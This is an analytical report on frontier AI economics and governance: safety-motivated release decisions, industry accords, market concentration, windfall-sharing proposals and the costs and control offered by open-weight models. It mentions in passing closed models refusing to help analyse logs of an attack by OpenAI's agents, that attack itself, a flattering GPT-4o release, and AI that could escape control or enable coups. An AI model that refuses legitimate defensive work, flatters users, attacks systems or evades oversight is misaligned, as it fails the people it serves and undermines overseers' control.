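### Delayed and restricted releases

Companies have also held products back. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight models for further safety tests, and OpenAI released them a few weeks later. OpenAI earns nothing directly when someone downloads one of these models, so the delay cost it little money.

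Anthropic gives up more by restricting Mythos. Its newest model, launched on 9 November 2026, comes in two versions. According to Observer, only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks for cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 has no such limit. Anthropic probably loses some sales this way, but it can sell Fable to most of the customers it turns away, and the organisations that get Mythos may pay well for a tool their competitors cannot buy. The restriction therefore shows that a company can limit access to dangerous abilities and still do good business, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would give up a large part of its income.

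A better test would come if a rival put an equally capable model on general sale. If Anthropic kept its checks while losing customers, that would be strong evidence that it puts safety ahead of sales. If it dropped them, that would suggest it had been careful only while it could afford to be, although Anthropic could reply that the checks no longer protected anyone, an argument anticipated in OpenAI's framework.

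Altman has also given safety as the reason for a financial decision. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Yeni Şafak gives a commercial reason for the delay, saying that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic's shares. If OpenAI goes public soon after a successful sale by Anthropic, without changing how it makes safety decisions, the commercial explanation will look correct.

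### Asking for a common limit

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for Safe Superintelligence. They wanted the means to slow AI down if it ever became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

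"Pacing the Frontier" appeared during a dispute about open models, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists three other industry statements from the same five days. Several of those suited their backers' businesses. Nvidia's chief executive defended open models, while Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on distillation. Immediate profit doesn't explain "Pacing the Frontier" as easily, because a slowdown would delay the products that the signatories' employers are spending so much to build. A slowdown could still help those employers by preserving their lead.

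Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" at which AI improves. Two months later, Anthropic released its new models and set a price range for its shares. Zvi interprets its IPO filing to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also plans to use its AI to build better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It admits that new models could then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

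A sincere company could behave this way, even though it may look like hypocrisy. In the example of three racing firms, each would welcome a common rule but speeds up without one. However, a company that had no wish to slow down could make the same speeches while waiting for an agreement it expected never to come. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage before its rivals join are better evidence of sincerity. Admitting evaluators is one such action, because it exposes the company's secrets and mistakes. It also helps make a common limit checkable, and rivals are unlikely to trust a limit that nobody can check. Publishing how much computing power goes into improving capabilities would be another.

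### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do, including in hacking and biology, and tries to prevent them from entering other systems unintentionally.
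- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards from outside.
- A committee of independent directors oversees all this and receives the reports.

No court can enforce the Accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so its audits could improve safeguards but would not slow the race.

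If these companies felt trapped in a race, they might have used this meeting to agree on a limit. They did not, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't feel trapped, because other things could explain it. Trump, the host, favours rapid development, and a limit on American companies would not have bound Chinese ones. The signatories also had different interests, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand quickly. An agreement among rivals to slow down might also have broken competition law.

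The audits could provide better evidence. An auditor may eventually find, just as a rival is about to launch a stronger model, that a company's safeguards do not work. The directors would then have to choose between fixing the safeguards and keeping up with the rival, and their minutes would record their reasons. Under the four layers, however, auditors report their findings to the directors and not to the public.

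## Does the market concentrate advanced AI in a few firms?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord include the makers of most of America's leading AI models. The group is this small because very few companies can afford to build a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. If their number falls further, customers will have fewer alternatives when a product disappoints them, and the remaining companies will have more control over a technology everyone else needs.

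### Why size pays

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a language model into training it, adapting it to particular uses, and running it. The developer pays for training once, however many customers it has. The computing alone for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Adapting a model costs much less, and running it costs little per answer. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), which was probably close to what they cost to produce.

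Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. A firm with a million customers must recover $1,000 from each, while a firm with 100 million needs only $10. The larger firm can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a better model. It can also use one model for many jobs, such as checking code and planning holidays, so it doesn't have to train another for each new market.

Training costs also limit how many firms can survive. Suppose customers pay the whole industry $60 billion a year more than it costs to answer their questions, and each firm must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up. The market can support six firms. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year. If training costs triple each year and the $60 billion only doubles, the market can support four firms after one year and two after two years.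 If revenue grows faster than training costs, it can support more. Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster.

### Chips, clouds and researchers

A well-funded newcomer may still be unable to get enough chips. In February 2024, Wells Fargo analysts estimated that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A firm without chips also struggles to hire, because researchers want to work where they can train the best models. Newcomers therefore have to pay extra to lure people away from the leaders.

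The largest technology companies own several of the things an AI developer needs. Google designs its own chips, rents out computing, trains models partly on data from YouTube, and uses those models in Gmail. This can make AI cheaper, since Google doesn't pay another company's profit margin at each stage, but it also means some AI developers depend on their competitors. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and its exclusive supplier of cloud computing, while developing its own models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. In October 2024 OpenAI used its own bargaining power to insist that new investors, including Nvidia, not back its rivals.

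A large company can also absorb a smaller one without formally buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million for a licence.

The sums have since grown enormously. A newcomer has to bid for chips against companies that can sign contracts on the scale of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments, though it doesn't need to commit that much itself.

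### When AI speeds up AI research

A company whose models help its own researchers may improve faster than its rivals because it is ahead. Suppose the leader's AI lets it do in ten months what takes a rival twelve. Its lead then grows by more than two months a year, and the bigger lead may increase its advantage in research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. The leader pulls away only if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. In the extreme case, an AI that improves itself without human help could leave every competitor behind and create a monopoly.

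A rival can catch up by renting the leader's models for its own research. Korinek and Vipra suggest ensuring that outsiders quickly get access to the leading companies' best tools. This would be difficult when the best tool is also dangerous. For example, a rule forcing Anthropic to share Mythos with every competitor would undermine the company's checks on who can use the model.

### Why rivals have kept up so far

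In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google took 7%. By November 2024, 16 developers had a model that people rated above the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model beat the fourth-ranked developer's best only 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

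Prices fell too. In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of GPT-4's output by 92% while making the model better and faster. Many observers thought the leading companies were barely covering the cost of running their models. Economists expect such thin margins when several firms sell nearly the same product, because the firms undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of serving one more customer. Models that anyone can download push prices down further.

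The early leader's market share did not protect it from new competitors. Anthropic was among the "others" in the 2023 figures but is now one of the leaders. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that it can lose market share as well.

Low prices may still lead to concentration later. A company that charges only what its answers cost to produce earns nothing towards training the next model, so it depends on investors. If they stop funding it, the weaker companies will close or sell themselves to larger ones. In several online platform markets, companies made similar losses for years before one or two survivors began to make very large profits.

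Chatbots differ from social networks because a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. A popular chatbot collects more data to learn from, but the economist Joshua Gans has shown that a smaller firm can catch up if extra data soon stops helping much. Habit probably protects the leaders more, since many people never try a second chatbot.

So far, a small group of companies has competed hard and their ranking has changed often, but the group's membership has been more stable. The four developers at the top in November 2024 (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic) all signed the Accord in 2026. xAI's success is weak evidence of what ordinary start-ups can do, because Musk could raise sums that hardly anyone else could.

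### Market power and political power

A firm has market power if it can keep prices well above costs without losing its customers. A large market share is weak evidence of this, because a firm may have won it by being better or cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the industry's supply chain, makes this point and recommends judging each market separately. The markets for models and chips could give opposite results. The evidence can conflict even within one market. Falling prices suggest that AI developers have little market power, but large customers accept one-sided contracts from them, which suggests the opposite.

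Political power here means control over what other people may do with AI. A company can have this power even when it faces strong competition for ordinary customers. Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos to look for weaknesses in software, and so influences who can defend themselves against hackers. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before their competitors could use it.

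A monopoly may have very little political power. A local electricity company often has no competitors, but it can't cut off a newspaper for criticising it, because the law requires it to treat similar customers alike. Korinek and Vipra suggest similar rules for AI if it becomes as essential as electricity. These rules would limit an AI company's power over its customers even if it remained the only seller.

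A price war among five AI companies therefore doesn't show that power is well distributed. All five might refuse the same customers, or one government could give orders to all of them. High prices don't show that a company can control anyone's politics, either. With AGI, market power and political power would probably be much harder to separate, because a company that controlled the supply of intellectual work would sell to nearly every other business. AGI could also create political power without any sales. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, warns that automated policing, propaganda and military work could make coups easier. Today, someone who seizes power needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse.

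### Would fewer firms be safer?

Most of the race models imply that more competitors make AGI more dangerous, but concern about concentrated power is a reason to want more of them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* discusses limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain. This might give the remaining firms room to work on safety, but it would also make a small group of companies richer and harder to challenge.

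Policies against concentration can make AI less safe. Governments could make developers share their research or encourage them to publish their models, which would help newcomers, including careless or malicious ones. Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to give up some competition for safety.

Bostrom thinks the right number of companies depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it could escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause for months to test its safeguards, which is hard with a rival close behind.

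Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes making one international project the only developer of AGI, for the safety a monopoly would offer. The project would be designed so that the leading country could not become a dictatorship. These aims are in tension because the project's backers would need enough power to stop every competing effort, yet other countries would still have to be able to restrain them.

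A rule that slowed every company would ease the dilemma, because several companies could remain in the market without racing. The inspectors who enforced it would gain some power, but inspecting other people's AI is a much narrower power than owning the only AGI.

### The windfall clause

Some proposals leave control with the companies and share out the money instead. Under the windfall clause, described by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, an AI company signs a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. (OpenAI helped to fund the report.) The suggested rates work like income tax bands:

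| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In a world economy of $100 trillion, the 20% rate would start at a profit of $1 trillion a year. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. The company would give away $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. A company whose profit equalled a tenth of world output would give away about 18%.

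Companies might sign because the promise costs them little while such profits are unlikely, and because it could improve their reputation and make governments less inclined to seize their assets. It could also make a race safer, as Bova and colleagues found. They suggest that the promises take effect only if every competitor signs. In their model, companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Requiring everyone to sign would also stop investors from moving their money to a rival that hadn't signed, but it would let a single company block the arrangement.

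A company that received a windfall would have a huge incentive to escape the promise. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher imagines a company with yearly profits of $11 trillion that spends up to $10 trillion on lawyers to find a loophole. This overstates the incentive, because under O'Keefe and colleagues' rates the company would owe about $2.3 trillion in a $100 trillion economy and would not pay its lawyers more than that. Even so, if drafting the clause had cost $10 million, the company could outspend the clause's drafters by 230,000 to one. One respondent to Leike's post pointed out that extra lawyers eventually stop helping, because the judge and the evidence matter more. That may be true in court, but the company could also spend money to change the law.

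A company might not need a loophole to escape a windfall clause if it can get the clause changed. O'Keefe and colleagues compare one version of the clause to OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI later gave up. An independent charity with a legal claim on the profits would probably resist such a change more firmly than OpenAI's own non-profit did. But companies become less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely, so a strong promise is easiest to get early.

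The clause would take effect very late. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that a company rich enough to trigger it could ignore it. They also doubt governments would let a company grow that large, since the United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked at under 2% of the country's output. They would rather spread ownership and opportunity earlier, for example by encouraging AI companies to sell shares to the public and helping more countries get computing power.

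O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause shares the profits from advanced AI but not control over it. Even if a company paid in shares, those shares would carry no votes, so they would give recipients no say in how the company used its AI.

Taxes could raise the same money with more democratic legitimacy, but governments spend most of their tax revenue on their own citizens. The windfall clause could help people in countries with no AI companies to tax.

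### Open global investment

Many savers already own a little of Google and Microsoft through index funds, as the forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out. Bostrom would spread ownership much further. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host country, probably the United States, sets safety rules but promises not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

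Bostrom hopes that foreign ownership of shares in AGI companies would make countries less desperate to win the race to AGI. A government that owned part of a foreign AGI company would profit from that company's success, and so would any of its politicians and business leaders who held shares. In terms of the race model that Bostrom developed with Armstrong and Shulman, this would reduce enmity. He admits that foreign ownership would not now persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, partly because the United States might refuse to sell them its best AI.

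Bostrom also argues that the model would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). It is about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and would be 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. But both figures describe extreme inequality, and an international project that gave every country a stake could distribute ownership more equally than either. Bostrom replies that such a project would be slow to set up and that the people who now hold power would probably not agree to it.

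The comparison also works better for profits than for control. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, and Anthropic's share structure has a similar effect. Someone in Kenya who bought Anthropic shares would gain if the company did well, but could not help outvote the founders on how it develops AI.

Foreign investors would also have to trust the host government's promises. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, or giving a group of countries digital keys so that enough of them acting together could shut down the company's computers. Either would make it harder for the United States to seize the company. But the government must be able to stop the company from releasing dangerous AI, and investors might regard a long ban on its main product as a form of seizure. Stronger legal protection for the company's property may therefore make it harder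 to restrain the company in an emergency.

Critics also say the model does nothing about misuse or AI that escapes control (Algon, 2025, *Open Global Investment*). Bostrom replies that governments could add measures against most of these dangers. Wei Dai objects that the model would reward the founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for responding to existing incentives, and prefers moral criticism. He would accept higher taxes on them, though not close to 100%.

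Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and is not strongly convinced of it. He also takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Several companies could still race each other. In the single-company version, the government might restrict rivals' access to chips and suspend competition law so that the company could buy those rivals, and its shareholders would then own a monopoly on AGI.

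## What does a downloadable model give people that a paid service does not?

Anyone who downloads a model can decide how to use it, though it pays no dividends. Shares in an AI company give people part of its profits but little say in how it uses its technology. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, argues for downloadable models and has the support of much of the technology industry. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

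A week before the letter, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington were talking about a crackdown on Chinese AI. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. They did, however, ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

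### The argument in the letter

The signatories expect open models to save money, because an organisation can use a cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. They also expect more competition, since any company with enough chips can sell access to a model whose weights are public. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that 16 companies sold access to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 through the online marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5 there. The 16 sellers all had the same model, so they could compete only on price, speed and service, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

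A downloadable model also gives its users more control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its own work and keep the adapted version even if it has a dispute with a supplier. The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer, because outside researchers can run an open model and inspect it for weaknesses, whereas a closed model can fail in ways they can't detect. Public weights make this inspection easier, though developers usually keep the training data secret.

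The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who did not sign, doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

### A copy nobody can withdraw

The owner of a closed model can change, reprice or withdraw it, but the maker of an open-weight model can't do any of this to a copy that someone has already downloaded. This may be the biggest difference from a paid service, though the letter promises freedom from lock-in without spelling it out.

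Users can lose access to a closed model suddenly. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). *The Undercut*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days and that American firms' use of Chinese models surged in the meantime. Even when a closed model is available, it may refuse a task. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*).

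The protection covers only the copy already downloaded. A model that was excellent in July may be mediocre a year later, and its maker can offer the next one on worse terms. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3. The licence for its predecessor, K2, only asked very large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to reach an agreement with Moonshot first, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* (Huang and Li) reports that Chinese officials were also in early talks about making developers restrict foreigners' access to models that contain sensitive technology.

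A developer that cannot change people's downloaded copies of a model also cannot fix the faults in them. OpenAI took about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone. If it had published those weights, each person who had downloaded them would have had to notice the problem and install a better model.

### What the signatories stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it profits when more people use them. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to rely less on its chips, partly by designing their own. Companies that run open models could replace some of the business Nvidia would lose.

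Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing. Google Cloud supported Kimi K3 from the day its weights came out, so Google can earn money from a rival's model that it didn't pay to train. Many of the smaller signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, sell access to open models as their main business. Other signatories are buyers. DoorDash, the delivery company, uses Chinese models, and the president of the coding platform Replit told Forlini that these models put welcome pressure on prices.

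OpenAI signed even though it mostly sells closed models and cheap open models could cut into its profits. Forlini suggests the company may be more worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has the clearest commercial reason not to sign, since it sells only closed models, but Amodei also opposes a ban on open ones.

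Two days before this letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published their own. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, their letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. Open models were already common among founders in Y Combinator's network, though their companies are hardly typical businesses.

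### Why buyers passed over cheaper models

Nagle and Yue found that most buyers had not switched to open models in 2025, even though open models were much cheaper. They studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when it handled just under 1% of the market for access to language models. Open models processed about 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned about 4% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was about a sixth of the closed models' price, and they scored about 90% as well as closed models on a test of graduate-level science.

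Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Moving all of them to the open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extending this to the whole market gives estimated savings of about $25 billion in 2025, and other methods give between $20 billion and $48 billion.

The estimate leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that companies build a lot of software around one model and cannot easily replace it. Some also have legal or security worries about Chinese developers. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. Nagle and Yue couldn't work out how much each reason matters. (Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.)

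Buyers may also notice differences in quality that benchmarks miss. The earlier example of a 20-step task showed that a small gap in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Demirer, an economist who has also studied OpenRouter, found that models with similar scores are popular for different jobs, and that programmers in particular rely on models close to the frontier. If buyers do notice such differences, part of the $25 billion is the price of quality they wanted.

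Usage has changed much more than spending since then. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026. On Vercel, another platform, DeepSeek's share of use rose from 1% in April to 23% in June, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. Low prices explain part of this gap, and so does the way companies divide work among models. DoorDash, for example, sends its hardest tasks to Anthropic's Fable and simpler ones to a Kimi model. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching models easy, so the market as a whole has probably moved less toward open-weight models than they have.

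Even people who never use open models may benefit if competition from those models forces closed developers to charge less. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5. The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* attributes both decisions to Chinese competition. That is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and OpenAI had already made GPT-4 much cheaper when open models were far weaker.

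### Revolut's coding bill

In April 2026 Revolut, a British digital bank, began running GLM, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, for about 2,000 engineers who had been using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. David Abitbol, its head of AI infrastructure, says in TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* that the cost fell by about 90%, to 30 cents per million tokens. The engineers share 56 Nvidia B200 chips.

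The 90% saving apparently leaves out cloud, staff and monitoring costs, and Abitbol has not said whether Revolut bought or rented the chips, according to the Italian magazine Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa*. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* lists rents of $1.73 to $2.60 an hour for a B200, so 56 of them would cost roughly $850,000 to $1.3 million a year, or $35 to $53 a month for each engineer. If that is a tenth of the old bill, Revolut previously paid $350 to $530 a month per engineer. If it also needs ten specialists, at $300,000 a year each, to keep the system running, they would add $125 a month per engineer and reduce the saving to between a half and two-thirds of the old bill.

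That would still be a large saving, and the engineers, who used to work under strict budgets, can now use the model as much as they like, including for debugging and paperwork. Revolut says the engineers spend 60% less time writing code, but nobody has compared them with a similar group that kept Claude and had no budget limit.

The switch also took skill and months of tuning, which cut the wait for a first response from more than ten seconds to 1.6 seconds, according to CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*. Revolut sends tasks with images to other models because GLM works only with text, and keeps Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for exceptional cases. A firm with 20 engineers would have to do much of the same tuning for a hundredth of the benefit.

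### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report examines three companies closely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the model behind its coding tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

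Uren writes that all three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies bought access through an API. The chairmen did not calculate what it costs a company to run a model itself, so the figure doesn't show what Airbnb saved.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This saves the two companies money, but somebody has to pay for training the next model. The lawmakers say that leading Chinese developers are operating at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing. If they are right, the price is low partly because of subsidies that Beijing or the developers' investors could end.

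Open weights remove a company's dependence on a seller but do much less to reduce its dependence on a particular model. DoorDash, for example, estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. Moonshot or Alibaba can't demand more money for a model DoorDash already has, but switching to another model would still be expensive.

The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap equipment American phone companies bought for years before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises their 12 recommendations, which include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and punishing illicit distillation. The chairmen also want the government to help build American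 open models that can compete on price and performance.

Uren thinks this last idea is the best. Uren also finds the chairmen vague about the security risks of Chinese models, since any AI system might have flaws that tests miss. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a way to get more American releases. Leading developers want protection from competition law so they can cooperate on security, and Congress could grant it to those that regularly publish capable open-weight models that pass independent risk tests.

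### The hardware for Kimi K3

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but very few people have the hardware to run it. According to *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the weights, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about half a byte each. Accelerators, the chips that run large models, commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone, at about 1.4 terabytes, would fill about 17.5 of them.

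K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training, and it uses only 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but not much memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

| What has to fit in memory | Size | Accelerators of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each | 1.4 TB | 18 |
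| The files as Moonshot published them | 1.56 TB | 20 |
| The files plus working memory for real users | about 2 TB | 25 |

The published files are bigger than the simple sum partly because the format stores scaling factors. The 2-terabyte estimate comes from the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). Since accelerators usually come in servers of eight, anyone who needs 25 would in practice use 32. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to Northflank, another cloud company.

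Newer chips have more memory, and Lambda, which also rents out computing, served one copy of K3 on 16 of them. At SemiAnalysis's prices, running 16 B200s day and night would cost about $240,000 to $360,000 a year. Volunteers have shrunk the model further by storing its weights less precisely, which can make a model worse. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits on a single server with eight H200 chips.

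A large company, a government or a well-funded university can afford a machine that could serve hundreds of people at once, but a village school or a family firm can't, and would have little use for one.

### Smaller models and rented ones

Small models run on ordinary hardware. At half a byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3-8B takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. But it is much less capable than a frontier model. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes a test on 64 real coding tasks. A model that fits on one accelerator solved about a third of them, while a frontier model solved 40. The largest open-weight model tested did as well as the frontier model but needed eight B200 accelerators.

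People who can't run the model themselves can rent access from a company that hosts it. When Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were already offering it through OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, so competition among the hosts had not yet lowered the price. The output price was higher than the $10 for Claude Sonnet 5, which isn't Anthropic's strongest model, and the $4.40 for GLM-5.2.

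If someone asks K3 a 1,000-token question and it produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the exchange costs 3.3 cents. Twenty such questions a day would cost about $20 a month, compared with $8 for ChatGPT's Go plan.

Renting a downloadable model from a host also gives up some of the advantages listed in the letter. The host can look at the customer's data unless it has promised not to, and it can raise its price or close down. If that happens, the customer can find the same model at another host or buy the hardware and run it in-house, whereas someone who loses access to Claude has to use a different model.

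### Who gets access

Free closed services already reach far more people directly. Almost a billion people were using ChatGPT each week in the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI's partner Revolut, and they needed only a phone and a connection. No comparable count exists for open models. Meta reported nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models in 2024, a figure that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeats, but one company can download the same model many times, and many people never use the model they download. Download counts also miss people who use an open model through another company's service, such as an Airbnb guest who may be talking to Qwen without knowing it.

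Supporters of open release have a good argument that it would help poorer countries, but very little data. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that communities could adapt open models to their own needs, which a foreign company might not find profitable to serve. It acknowledges that they would need training and support, that few open models had easy interfaces, and that the total cost depends on an organisation's skills. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of wider benefits. Its best figures come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and had a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These figures are only indirectly linked to open models, and programmers are a small and relatively fortunate group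 in any country.

Some governments have used open weights to get a national model without paying for all of its training. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Qwen, and Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A country poorer than Singapore or Japan could do the same on a smaller scale, but it would have to pay for chips and for engineers whom foreign companies also want to hire.

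A person in such a country would probably get more immediate help from a free chatbot, as long as its owner offers it there and keeps funding it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, for example, and a video creator in Chengdu told The Business Times that Anthropic kept blocking his accounts. Free plans also have limits, and ChatGPT's includes advertisements in a growing number of countries.

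Revolut gives customers up to 12 months of ChatGPT Go, a paid service, at no extra cost, depending on their plan. Its own engineers work with a downloadable model, which OpenAI cannot reprice or switch off.

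## Does open release spread capability or leave control with those who train the models?

Revolut's copy of GLM won't improve on its own. To download a better model, the bank must wait for a developer to train and publish one. Open release therefore weakens the leading companies' control only if the published models are good enough and developers keep publishing them.

### How to measure a lag in months

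The usual measure is the capability gap, the time since a closed model first scored as high as today's best open-weight model on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this gap for 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

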